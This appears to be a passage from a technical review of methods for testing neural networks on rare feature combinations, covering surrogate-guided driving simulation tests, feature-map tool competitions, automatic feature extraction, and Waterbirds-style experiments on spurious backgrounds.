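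## Generating tests for chosen road and driving features in simulation

DeepAtash has to try many inputs before it reaches a chosen cell, and for a driving model each input requires a simulated drive. A drive can take several minutes, according to *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025). Even if a drive on a short road takes only half a minute, a ten-hour run allows only 1,200 drives.

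Behavioural features are known only after the drive, so DeepAtash would also have to simulate many roads just to find out which cell each road belongs to.

In 2024, Zohdinasab and colleagues presented DeepAtash-LR, a version of DeepAtash for driving models. It predicts the outcome of a drive with surrogate models, which are formulas that are quick to compute, and simulates only the roads that look promising.

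### Predicting a drive before simulating it

DeepAtash-LR describes each test with two of four features from the earlier road maps: turn count, maximum curvature (1 divided by the radius of the tightest turn, so a sharper turn has a higher value), mean lateral position (the car's average position in its lane) and steering variation. The first two follow from the shape of the road. Three surrogate models predict the other two and the closeness to failure. The "LR" in the tool's name stands for linear regression, which predicts a value ŷ from numbers x₁ to xₚ that describe the road:

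ŷ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Training chooses the constants β that minimize the sum of squared errors on past drives. Zohdinasab and colleagues compared this method with small neural networks. They collected two hours of simulated drives to train both, then measured the average error on 40 random roads.

| Predicted quantity | Linear regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean lateral position | 2.08 | 26.06 |
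| Steering variation | 27.83 | 31.21 |
| Closeness to failure | 0.31 | 0.21 |

They chose linear regression, mainly because it predicted lateral position much better than the network did. The network was better at predicting failure. It took up to four seconds longer to train, which hardly matters in a ten-hour run.

Neither method predicted steering variation well. Linear regression's average squared error was 793, close to the square of its average error (775), so nearly all its predictions were wrong by about the same amount. They may have had a constant bias that placed roads in the wrong cells.

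The search works as follows:

1. Generate 80 random valid roads and start with the 48 closest to the target cell.
2. For the first part of the run, simulate every new road and save the results as training data.
3. Train the three surrogate models.
4. In each later round, copy the current roads, move their control points and predict how the car would drive on the new versions. Replace up to two of the worst roads with fresh ones.
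5. If the prediction places a road in the target cell or directly next to it, simulate the road. Use the real result to decide whether it enters an archive of at most ten roads.
6. Select ten roads for the next round.

As with the digits, only the failures in the archive count at the end. Every road in the archive has been through the simulator, so a wrong prediction can't create a false failure. But the search can miss a real failure if the surrogates wrongly place a road far from the target, because it never simulates that road. The surrogates are also not trained on drives after step 3, and the researchers suggest retraining them at intervals.

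### Failures in and around the chosen cells

Zohdinasab and colleagues tested a DAVE-2 model that they had trained on the BeamNG simulator autopilot's drives along 40 random roads. The model completed all ten of their test roads, but ten roads are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate.

The targets were one dark, one grey and one white cell from each of three maps that DeepHyperion-CS had produced, each for a different pair of features. The map of turn count and steering variation had no dark cell, which left eight targets. DeepAtash-LR ran ten times on each target, for ten hours per run. The table shows the average number of failing roads per run in or next to the target, with the number inside the target in brackets.

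| Target | Features | DeepAtash-LR | DeepHyperion-CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Curvature and lateral position | 6.7 (5.3) | 0.9 (0.1) |
| Dark | Curvature and turn count | 7.4 (6.4) | 1.5 (0.1) |
| Grey | Curvature and lateral position | 5.8 (4.6) | 2.3 (0.1) |
| Grey | Curvature and turn count | 4.1 (0.7) | 1.2 (0.1) |
| Grey | Turn count and steering variation | 3.7 (1.7) | 0.4 (0.1) |
| White | Curvature and lateral position | 4.7 (4.7) | 1.0 (0) |
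| White | Curvature and turn count | 7.8 (7.2) | 0.3 (0) |
| White | Turn count and steering variation | 2.0 (0) | 0 (0) |

DeepAtash-LR found failures in all three grey cells, so a driving model, like the digit classifier, can fail on combinations that earlier tests had not marked as error-prone. However, it averaged fewer than one failure per run in the grey cell for curvature and turn count. It never produced a failure inside the white cell for turn count and steering variation. That combination may be impossible, or the poor steering predictions may have misdirected the search.

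The paper's headline result is that DeepAtash-LR generated up to 60 times as many failing inputs on target as DeepHyperion-CS. The ratio is correct, but DeepHyperion-CS found very few failing roads on target. In ten runs per target, it found one for each of five targets and none for the other three, an average of 0.06 per run. Five more would have halved the ratio. Counting roads in neighbouring cells too lowers the ratio to five or six.

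The researchers picked these feature pairs partly because DeepHyperion-CS had explored them less thoroughly, which also favoured DeepAtash-LR. However, the archive limited DeepAtash-LR to ten failures per run.

To measure the effect of the surrogates, Zohdinasab and colleagues ran the original DeepAtash on three of the targets. In 60 runs, it found no failures in or next to any of these targets. They concluded that focused testing of driving models is feasible only with a surrogate.

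The figures leave some doubt about this explanation. On the dark target for curvature and turn count, the surrogates raised the number of search rounds only from 133 to 183, yet failures in or near the target rose from 0 to 7.4 per run. DeepHyperion-CS, which has no surrogate and doesn't aim at a target, still found 1.5 in the same ten hours. Something else, such as its settings for driving, may have limited the original DeepAtash.

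As with the digits, the researchers didn't choose their targets by counting training examples, and such a count might not have helped much here. If each of the 40 training roads fills one cell, at least 585 of the 625 cells on a 25-by-25 map have no training road, and the model probably handles many of those well. It learns from single camera images, so it can often manage a new sequence of turns if it has seen each kind of turn before.

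### Training the driving model on the failures

Zohdinasab and colleagues then added 80% of the failing roads for each pair of features to the original training data and trained the model for 20 more epochs. They kept the other 20% for testing. The steering error in the table is the average difference between the model's steering angle and the correct one.

| Features | Held-out failing roads completed | Ordinary test roads completed | Steering error on held-out roads | Steering error on ordinary roads |
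|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature and lateral position | 0% → 75% | 100% → 99% | 0.104 → 0.080 | 0.025 → 0.019 |
| Curvature and turn count | 0% → 57% | 100% → 93% | 0.150 → 0.103 | 0.025 → 0.019 |
| Turn count and steering variation | 0% → 58% | 100% → 100% | 0.122 → 0.101 | 0.025 → 0.019 |

On average, the retrained driving model completed 63% of the held-out roads, whereas the retrained digit classifier read more than 99% of its held-out digits correctly. The driving model improved less even though it received more new data relative to its original training set. A single run on each target of a pair produced between 6 and 19 failing roads, compared with 40 roads in the original set, while the added digits equalled about 1% of the original digits.

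The drop from 100% to 93% on ordinary roads was not statistically significant, and the researchers call the regression minimal. But with only ten test roads, they could easily have missed a real loss. Steering error on the same roads fell by more than a fifth. So a model can steer more accurately on average and still leave its lane more often, because a few bad angles in a sharp turn are enough to take it out of the lane.

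As in the digit experiment, part of the improvement may come from the extra training itself. The researchers didn't compare training on the targeted roads with training on the same number of random roads.

### Feature maps in driving-test competitions

Researchers have also used feature maps to judge test generators. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which six generators each had three hours per run to produce roads that made a car leave its lane. The organisers placed the failing roads on a map with four features: the range of directions in which the road runs, maximum curvature, steering variation and mean lateral position. They divided each feature into ten intervals, so the map had 10,000 cells.

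They measured the features only from 30 metres before the failure to 30 metres after it. This prevents a long, gentle stretch of road from affecting the map position of a failure in one sharp turn, as it can in maps that describe whole roads.

The score for run i was

relative coverage = |Cᵢ| / |C_A|

where Cᵢ is the set of cells the generator filled with failures in that run and C_A is the set that all the generators filled in all their runs. The score therefore depends on who else takes part, and doesn't show how much of the map anyone has explored. On the DAVE-2 model, the six generators found about 73 failures between them in 30 runs, so they can have filled at most 73 of the 10,000 cells.

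The winner was CRAG, which uses combinatorial testing to choose the lengths and curvatures of road sections. It won again the following year, when Biagiola and Klikovits (2024), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, compared three generators. In that contest, the generator with the most failures was not the one with the most varied failures:

| Generator | Failures per run, BeamNG.AI | Map coverage, BeamNG.AI | Failures per run, DAVE-2 | Map coverage, DAVE-2 |
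|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 41.2 | 0.11 | 16.8 | 0.14 |
| AmbieGenVAE | 48.8 | 0.13 | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| OptAngle | 167.2 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.02 |

OptAngle caused far more BeamNG.AI failures than any other generator but covered the smallest part of the map, so many of its failures were probably alike. The organisers also clustered the failures by similarity and counted how many clusters each generator reached, and the results agreed with the map.

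BeamNG.AI is a rule-based program that knows the whole road in advance. Its results can't be compared directly with DAVE-2's, because it drove at up to 70 km/h and DAVE-2 at up to 25 km/h. But BeamNG.AI has no training data, so its failures show that some combinations of curvature and direction are hard for reasons other than training. The same reasons may explain a dark cell on a map of a trained model.

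Two later contests on testing self-driving cars set a different task and made little or no use of maps. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, in which tools had to pick tests likely to fail from a collection of 32,580 existing ones. Of the tests the best tool selected, 80% failed, compared with 38% in a random selection. The only measure of diversity was the average curvature of the roads, and it didn't clearly separate the tools.

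In the next contest, which Aryan, Starace and colleagues (2026) describe in *ICST Tool Competition 2026*, tools had to order existing tests so that failures came early. The contest did not measure diversity, so a tool could do well by putting many nearly identical failures first.

### How maps differ between simulators

All the DeepAtash-LR results come from a single simulator, and a cell that is dark in one simulator may not be dark in another. *Two is Better Than One* compared maps of the same three driving models in BeamNG, in the Udacity simulator, and in a digital twin, a detailed software copy of a real one-sixteenth-scale car. All three simulators ran the same roads, so any difference between the maps came from the simulators and not from the tests.

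The failure probabilities in BeamNG and Udacity correlated only moderately with those in the twin, from 0.43 to 0.73 when the models drove with ordinary simulator images and from 0.34 to 0.52 when a neural network made the images look more like photographs. In one cell, for roads with three curves and a maximum curvature of 0.25, DAVE-2 failed in Udacity but completed every road in BeamNG and in the twin. A developer with only the Udacity map might have collected training data for a failure that doesn't occur in the twin.

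The researchers combined the two maps by multiplying the failure probabilities in each cell. The combined map matched the twin better than either map alone in four of six cases. Multiplication is a conservative way to identify failures, because a cell that fails 85% of the time in both simulators gets a combined value of only 72%. That cell would change from dark to grey with the 80% threshold that Zohdinasab and colleagues use.

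Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, checked how many failures found in one simulator also occur in others. They tested three lane-keeping models in BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, which contains the small car's digital twin. They took up to three failing roads from each failing cell on a map of turn count and curvature, and reran each road five times in the simulators that the search had not used. A failure counted as valid only if the car left its lane every time.

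Only 47% of the failures from searches in one simulator were valid. The models had trained on images from all three simulators, so unfamiliar graphics can't be the main reason the rest were invalid. When the search looked for roads where the model failed in two simulators, 70% of the failures were valid. Part of this improvement follows from the search method, because these failures had already occurred in two simulators and had to recur in only one more to count as valid.

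The best pair of simulators depended on the model, so a tester can't rely on one pair for every model. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of DAVE-2's failures were valid, compared with only 25% for a model that also receives a planned path.

### Rare combinations with traffic and weather

All the maps so far come from tests on plain roads in clear weather without other traffic, so a grey cell for sharp turns is not evidence about sharp turns in rain, at night or with a pedestrian in the road. In their 2026 report, Aryan and colleagues still list obstacles and environmental factors as plans for future contests.

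Adding these features makes a map much larger. Five kinds of weather and four levels of traffic would increase the competition map from 10,000 cells to 200,000, and one three-minute drive in each cell would take 10,000 hours in total. Random testing doesn't solve this problem. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that randomly chosen routes are unlikely to cover rare road layouts such as roundabouts well, and suggests using combinatorial testing to build such layouts deliberately.

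Researchers who test complete driving systems often use CARLA, an open-source simulator of city traffic. Foresee, the tool that Naziri and Stocco describe, starts from drives in which nothing went wrong. It uses the positions and speeds of nearby road users to find near misses, extracts the few seconds around each one, and reruns them with small changes, such as replacing a slow car with a faster model or changing the steering of the nearest vehicle.

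Foresee found 38% more failures than an existing failure predictor and 129% more than a method that chose moments at random. But the new steering angle can be anything from full left to full right, so some of the collisions may have been impossible for the tested car to avoid. The experiments also measured only failures, so they don't show whether the systems' training data lacked similar situations.

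*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) tests the driving system InterFuser, starting from about 800 scenes in four CARLA towns and eight weather conditions. This is an average of 25 scenes for each of the 32 pairs of town and weather. The researchers limited the number of scenes per route and weather condition to keep the set balanced. A balanced test set does not show whether InterFuser's training data was balanced.

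Other recent work measures how many combinations a set of tests covers. In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), tests of CARLA's built-in autopilot covered 87% of the combinations that the researchers had identified as critical. *WM-Cov* (2026) proposes a score for tests in simulators that work like world models, which are neural networks that generate the scene as the car drives. The score combines the coverage of single features with the coverage of pairs:

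Cov = α Σ w_d Cov_d + (1 − α) Cov_pair

Here Cov_d is the share of feature d's values that the tests include, w_d is the weight of that feature, and α sets the balance between coverage of individual values and coverage of pairs. The features include driving conditions, the kind of interaction between road users, the level of risk and the type of failure. If α is 0.5, a test set that covers every individual value but only 60% of the pairs scores 80%, so a tester should also look at the two kinds of coverage separately.

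Both figures describe the tests. *TaCarla* (2026) offers a starting point for studying the training data. It presents a data set for end-to-end driving models, which go directly from sensor data to driving decisions. The data set covers 36 kinds of traffic situation in CARLA, and the paper reports that it contains more right turns than left turns because of the routes used. This is an imbalance in a single feature, not a missing combination. A researcher could look for rare combinations by counting left turns in each traffic situation, then train a model on the data and test whether it fails more often on those combinations.

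## Finding the features automatically

A researcher can count left turns in each traffic situation because the data set records both. Photographs rarely come with such labels, and many properties that may matter, such as the clutter behind a teddy bear, have no obvious formula. Several tools therefore find the features automatically, some as numbers inside a neural network and others as words. The numbers are available for any image, but a developer who wants to fill a gap needs a description of what to photograph.

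### Map axes from a neural network

Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella (2026), in *Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems through Illumination Search*, present DeepTheia, a successor to DeepHyperion-CS that doesn't need people to name or measure features. It works as follows:

1. Pass each image through a neural network and record the output of one of its last layers, a long list of numbers. The network can be the classifier under test or VGG16, a general-purpose network for recognising images.
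2. Reduce the list to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images vary most.
3. Use these two numbers as the axes of a map with 25 ranges each, and search the map as DeepHyperion-CS does.

If the layer's outputs for an image are a₁ to aₙ, its position on the first axis is

y₁ = w₁(a₁ − m₁) + … + wₙ(aₙ − mₙ)

where mᵢ is the average of output i over the training images of that class. The analysis chooses the weights w, whose squares add up to 1, so that y₁ varies as much as possible. The second axis captures as much of the remaining variation as it can. Each axis therefore mixes a large number of outputs, and a high value on it has no name like "bold" or "tilted".

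Photographs also can't be changed by editing curves, as digits can, so DeepTheia uses a diffusion model to generate a variation of each photograph, with a prompt such as "A photo of pizza". Diffusion models didn't reliably keep the intended class in tests by Maryam and colleagues, so the prompt doesn't guarantee a pizza in the result, although the DeepTheia researchers write that it does.

To check whether the maps separate failures from correct answers, Zohdinasab and colleagues calculated the impurity of each filled cell:

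impurity = 1 − (p² + (1 − p)²)

where p is the cell's misbehaviour probability. Impurity is 0 if all the inputs in a cell fail or none do, and 0.5 if half of them fail.

| Images | Source of the axes | Filled cells | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digit 5 | People: tilt and boldness | 288.6 | 0.031 |
| MNIST, digit 5 | People: discontinuity and boldness | 269.2 | 0.070 |
| MNIST, digit 5 | People: tilt and discontinuity | 279.2 | 0.083 |
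| MNIST, digit 5 | Classifier under test | 262.5 | 0.028 |
| MNIST, digit 5 | VGG16 | 346.3 | 0.052 |
| ImageNet, pizza | Classifier under test | 146.4 | 0.021 |
| ImageNet, pizza | VGG16 | 185.4 | 0.011 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | Classifier under test | 163.9 | 0.061 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | VGG16 | 159.2 | 0.047 |

On digits, the automatic axes did about as well as the best pair that people had chosen. The classifier's own axes have low impurity partly because its last layers hold the information from which it computes its answer. VGG16 doesn't have this advantage, so its result is better evidence that automatic axes can work.

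The ImageNet figures are harder to judge because there is no map with human-chosen features to compare them with. About 40% of the filled cells held a single image, which always gives an impurity of 0. Impurity is also low wherever failures are rare. If 1% of the images in every cell failed, the map would have an impurity of 0.02 but would not show where the model is weak.

### Whether people can understand the cells

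Zohdinasab and colleagues then asked online workers to compare two groups of four images, one from a single cell and the other from cells at least nine steps apart. For each data set, the workers completed 40 surveys of ten comparisons. They judged the single-cell images more alike in 78.25% of comparisons, for both digits and photographs.

According to the paper's abstract, this groups failures in a way people can understand, but survey respondents weren't asked what the images had in common. Some images in a cell may also be variations of the same photograph, so they would look alike whatever the axes measured. A developer who sees four similar pizzas still has to work out whether the topping, the lighting or the camera angle causes the classifier to fail.

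The developer can skip this step by training the classifier on the failing images themselves. For digits, this raised accuracy on held-out failures from 0% to more than 99.5%, without lowering accuracy on the original test set. For pizzas, accuracy on held-out failures rose to 51% with the classifier's own axes and 63% with those of VGG16. The results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points for VGG16.

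Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from about 79% to 77%. The researchers don't consider this drop significant, but it is larger than any change in the digit experiments. The training procedure probably caused it, because accuracy fell by the same amount when they trained a model on ten ordinary generated pizza images instead of failing ones. They tested that model only on other ordinary pizza images, so it is unclear whether this training would also have corrected DeepTheia's failures.

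### Combinations in a compressed code

A network's internal values can also define which inputs are rare. *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to test whether rare inputs expose more faults. Its tool, CIT4DNN, works on the compressed code of a variational autoencoder.

Training pushes each number in the code towards a standard normal distribution, so most values are close to 0 and few are above 2 or below −2. CIT4DNN divides each number into 20 ranges of equal probability. It then builds a covering array, in which every combination of ranges for any three numbers appears in at least one row, and the autoencoder turns each row into an image.

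The tool measures rarity by the distance of the code from the centre:

r = √(z₁² + z₂² + … + zₖ²)

where z₁ to zₖ are the numbers in the code. In a code with two numbers, the values 2.1 and 2.1 give a distance of 2.97. Each value is only moderately unusual, but barely 1% of images would have a code that far from the centre. CIT4DNN also treats codes unusually close to the centre as rare.

In the main experiment, the rare region held about 1 in 10,000 images. For MNIST, an hour of random sampling produced 1.5 billion codes but covered only 88% of the triples in that region. CIT4DNN covered all of them in 74 seconds with about 16,000 images.

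Dola and colleagues counted a fault whenever two models trained on the same data disagreed. For steering and heading angles, the two answers had to point in opposite directions and differ by more than 5% of the range. Dividing their fault counts by the number of tests gives these rates:

| Data set | Disagreement, central 99% of codes | Disagreement, rare codes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.2% | 19.6% |
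| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 18.6% | 24.6% |
| TaxiNet (aircraft on a runway) | 12.9% | 17.0% |
| Udacity (simulated driving) | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Rare inputs exposed far more disagreements on MNIST and somewhat more on three other data sets, but no more on the driving data. The driving result may be weak evidence about driving models, because the autoencoder for the driving data was the worst of the five at reproducing the variety of real images.

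The increases elsewhere may also come partly from poor images. The two SVHN classifiers were right on 96% and 95.67% of real test images. At least one must be wrong whenever they disagree, so they disagreed on at most 8.3% of those images. They disagreed on 18.6% of the images generated from the central region, so many of these must be harder than real ones, or unreadable. Images generated from codes far from the centre may well be worse, but the researchers checked realism only for images from the central region.

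The experiments don't show whether the training data lacked these combinations either, because "rare" here means improbable under the autoencoder's code. But a developer can measure readable features of the generated images. When Dola and colleagues did this for digits, images generated from a mixture of ordinary and rare codes filled more cells on maps of tilt, boldness and discontinuity than those from DeepHyperion-CS. Their method took less than two minutes, compared with an hour for DeepHyperion-CS.

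DeepFeature, the tool from *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, looks for vulnerable groups of units inside the network instead of gaps in the data. For each group, it changes an image slightly so as to disturb that group's output as much as possible. It then calculates

attack score = 1 − (correct answers after the changes) / (correct answers before)

In one house-number classifier, disturbing the third group in the first layer made less than 4% of the correct answers wrong, while disturbing the first group made 59% to 69% wrong. DeepFeature then selects test images that disturb the most vulnerable groups. It found up to 49% more faults than selection by neuron coverage, but a vulnerable group doesn't correspond to a kind of photograph that a developer could collect.

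### Starting from written requirements

In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder and colleagues avoid unnamed axes by starting from requirements written in words. The "if" part of each requirement describes a feature combination, and the "then" part limits the model's answer. For example, if a vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead in the same lane, the driving model must not accelerate. A tester can therefore judge the model's answer to a generated scene without knowing the exact correct acceleration.

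A program labels the data to find matching training images for the generator. For driving scenes, it reads the labels from a graph that records each object and its position relative to the car. For faces and animals, a model that answers questions about images gives a yes or no for each property. Across 19 requirements for digits, faces and driving, 91.9% of the generated images matched the description, according to classifiers trained to check them.

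Because the combination is in words, a person can see when the description itself is the problem. The driving model often failed to slow down for a red or yellow light, but in the failures that Mozumder and colleagues examined, the light was far away. They suggest adding a distance to the requirement. The failures for the green-light requirement all showed a vehicle close ahead, so the researchers removed scenes with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead from the generator's training images. Only one of 1,000 new tests then failed, and that image didn't match the description either.

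Testing against written requirements can also reveal feature combinations that the requirements don't mention. Mozumder and colleagues generated pictures of animals with an exoskeleton, antennae and six legs, which three ImageNet classifiers had to label as some kind of insect. About 36% of the 932 failures were shared by all three, and the most common wrong answers were "cardoon" and "daisy". In one picture, a moth sits on a daisy. More photographs of insects on flowers would be easy to collect but might not help, because "daisy" is a reasonable answer if the classifier can give only one label.

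Readable labels can still be wrong. Mozumder and colleagues looked at ten face images that were labelled as showing both glasses and wavy hair but that a separate classifier had rejected. One person had no glasses and four didn't have wavy hair. A count based on such labels would overstate how many examples of the combination the data set has.

### Describing what one collection lacks

If a developer has photographs from both training and use, software can look for differences between them and describe those differences in words. *LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) defines a missing mode as a concept that is much more common in one collection than in the other, and presents a tool that looks for missing modes in two ways.

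One method starts with CLIP, a network that represents images and text as vectors in the same space. A sparse autoencoder splits each image's vector into many signals, most of which are zero for any given image. The method names each signal after the closest of 20,000 common English words, then ranks the signals by how much their distributions differ between the two image collections being compared.

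The list of words may lack the right concept, so the other method trains a small classifier to predict which collection an image came from. It picks the ten most characteristic images from each collection, and a language model summarises the differences between their captions.

In the main test, every image contained the same kind of object, such as a dog. For example, one collection included dogs with surfboards but none with motorcycles, and the other had the reverse. Since every image shows a dog, a word missing from a collection, such as "motorcycle", means that the collection lacks the combination of a dog and that object. The images that distinguished a collection, such as those of dogs with surfboards, made up about 5% to 50% of it.

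Flora and colleagues scored the answers by their similarity in meaning to the correct word, with 1 for a perfect match. The sparse autoencoder method averaged 0.55, compared with 0.30 for an earlier tool that captions randomly chosen images. Combining both methods raised the score to 0.68. These scores use the best of five suggestions, so a developer who doesn't know the answer still has to choose among them. Some low-scoring suggestions are still useful. For a collection with more horses, the tool suggested "pasture", which accurately describes where such photographs come from.

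LatentDiff also works on large collections, but its output becomes vaguer. On more than a million ImageNet photographs, the score was 0.41, and it returned "builder" when the missing category was buildings. The comparison doesn't involve running a classifier, and neither does counting missing combinations.

### Grouping a model's errors

Other methods start from the model's mistakes and look for an error slice, a describable subset of the data with a clearly higher error rate than average. Some label every image, then search for combinations of labels where the model makes many errors. Others group similar images, then use a model to describe each group.

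In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) first tried grouping on a classifier of 93 dog breeds that was 90% accurate. They represented each of 887 test photographs as a list of numbers and subtracted the average for its breed, which left mostly information about the surroundings. They then grouped the results and gave ten images from each group to a language model, which described in five terms what the images shared.

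This produced nine groups, including dogs in snow, dogs on furniture and dogs at shows. The classifier's accuracy was lowest, at 71%, on a group of blurred or low-resolution images with cluttered backgrounds. That description is clear enough to guide data collection, but the group had only 14 images, of which the classifier got four wrong. If its true accuracy were 90% in every group, it would still make at least four errors on 14 images about 4% of the time, and having nine groups raises the chance of such a result in at least one of them. The method also left 53% of the photographs ungrouped.

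The descriptions were less useful for military vehicles in three videos from Ukraine. The groups largely matched the videos. The group with the lowest accuracy, 44%, consisted almost entirely of poor-quality footage from one video, but its description, "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", didn't mention image quality. Alblas and colleagues conclude that the file records would have been just as informative.

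Full sentences can be more specific than lists of terms. In *GH-ESD* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues use a language model to write sentences describing situations where an object detector might fail, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. A second model scores from 0 to 1 how well each object in the test images fits a sentence. The method keeps the sentence if errors become more likely as the score rises.

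The method produced 102 sentences for a set of failures that experts had already grouped, and 74% of the sentences matched one of the experts' groups. An earlier method produced 3,666 combinations of labels, 36% of which matched. Labels such as "bicycle" and "hidden" don't record what is hiding the bicycle. A language model judged the matches, so the percentages depend on its judgement.

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection, that these explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer. They study models that first predict named concepts and then use those predictions to choose a class. Their method groups errors in which the model got the same concepts wrong. The explanation comes from the model's own calculation, but the method can't be applied directly to an ordinary classifier, which has no such concepts.

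### Which gaps a developer can fill

The approaches differ most in whether a person can read the result and collect data for it.

| Approach | Result | Can a person tell what to collect? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepTheia | Failing images in a cell with unnamed axes | Only by working out what the images share |
| CIT4DNN | Images with improbable codes | Only after measuring readable features on them |
| DeepFeature | Vulnerable groups of units and images that disturb them | No |
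| *RBT4DNN* | Failures for a written combination | Yes, if the images match the description |
| LatentDiff | Words for what a collection lacks | Usually, but not whether the model needs it |
| Error grouping | A description of images with many errors | Yes, if the description is specific |

Zhang and colleagues also used a description to improve a model. They searched the detector's training data for bicycles partly hidden by people and gave those images more weight in further training. Average precision for bicycles, a measure of detection quality that runs from 0 to 100, rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Further training on all bicycle images raised it only to 28.6. Some of the extra gain may come from the weighting method, since they didn't try giving more weight to a random set of bicycle images. The experiment also used photographs already in the training set, so it doesn't show what collecting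 new ones would achieve.

A readable description also doesn't help judge a combination that the test data lack. One proposed weakness was cars largely hidden by trees, but the test images had too few examples to confirm or reject it. A developer would know what to photograph, but would have to test the model on those photographs before deciding whether to add more to the training set.

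## Training experiments that withhold or starve combinations

Training experiments can show whether a model fails on a rare combination because it was trained on too few examples, which a map of failures can't show. They can do this because researchers choose which combinations the training data include and keep the rest of the training nearly the same.

### Birds on the wrong background

A widely used experiment of this kind is Waterbirds, the collection on which Bai and Zhi's coverage method failed. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or forest. In the training images, they put about 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. *SAGE* (2026) lists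 the counts:

| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

The training set has 1,113 waterbirds and 3,554 land backgrounds, but only 56 images combine the two.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They measured its accuracy on each of the four groups and reported the lowest, called the worst-group accuracy. They also reported an average weighted by each group's share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so errors on them barely affect the average.

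They compared three ways of training:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Group-balanced | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. Group-balanced training draws images from each group with equal probability, so the network sees each waterbird on land about 62 times as often as each landbird on land. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) concentrates on whichever group the network currently handles worst. It chooses the weights θ that achieve

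min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss on group g.

Balanced training used the same 56 photographs of waterbirds on land as ordinary training, yet worst-group accuracy rose by 24 points. Much of the failure therefore comes from the imbalance between groups rather than the small number of examples. Worst-group accuracy can also be low when the smallest group has many more examples. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 training images, yet worst-group accuracy was only 47.8% with ordinary training, compared with 83.3% with balanced training.

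Developers can use these remedies only if they already know about the gap. Balanced training and group DRO both need a group label for every training image. Sagawa and colleagues also chose their training settings by worst-group accuracy on a separate set of labelled images.

### How the background becomes a shortcut

The rule "water means waterbird" is correct for 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. It is also easy to learn. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) explain in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* that backgrounds tend to have simple features and often fill most of the picture, whereas telling a gull from a crow requires details of shape and plumage.

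Once the network uses this rule, only 240 images still cause large errors, and a large network can memorise them individually. With ordinary training and standard settings, the network of Sagawa and colleagues correctly classified every training image, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but only 60% of new images in its worst group. Checking its accuracy on the training images would not have revealed the problem.

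The network may still have learned what a waterbird looks like. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, describe a network that detects both the bird and the background but gives the background too much weight in its last layer. Suppose the last layer adds 1 point for a waterbird's shape and 2 for water, subtracts 1 for a landbird's shape and 2 for land, and answers "waterbird" if the total is positive. A gull in a forest gets 1 − 2 = −1, so the answer is "landbird". If the background's weight falls to 0.5, the total becomes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the answer is correct, although the network still detects the same things.

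This suggests that retraining only the last layer, on images the network has not seen, could repair the network with little computation. Hill and colleagues found that this brought no improvement when the new images were as unbalanced as the original training data, but large improvements when the groups were closer to equal in size. In Roder and Schweighofer's experiments, retraining the last layer on groups of equal size raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 90.7%.

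### Removing the rare groups altogether

Waterbirds on land, with 56 images, are an under-represented combination. Roder and Schweighofer also removed all 240 images of the two rare groups, which leaves two white cells on a map of the training data.

| Training method | Worst-group accuracy with rare groups | Worst-group accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
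| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 90.7% | 15.1% |

Removing 5% of the images lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy by more than 40 points, to below chance. The loss of data alone can't explain this, because a classifier that guessed on these images would still be right about half the time. This one did worse because it relied on the background, which indicated the wrong answer.

Balancing no longer helps because each kind of bird now appears against only one background. The remaining images contain no evidence about whether the bird or the background determines the label.

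*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports a smaller drop in a similar comparison, from 64.9% to 46.4%. Both drops are substantial, but their size evidently depends on the details of training.

Roder and Schweighofer then created the missing combinations. They marked the bird in 287 images and trained a small network to separate birds from backgrounds. Their program fills the hole each bird leaves and pastes the birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds during training. The classifier reached a worst-group accuracy of about 92% without any original images of the rare groups. This suggests the combinations were not especially hard to recognise once the classifier had seen them. However, the test images are also birds pasted onto backgrounds, so the method closely copies how Sagawa and colleagues made the test. It may work less well on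 unedited photographs of gulls in forests.

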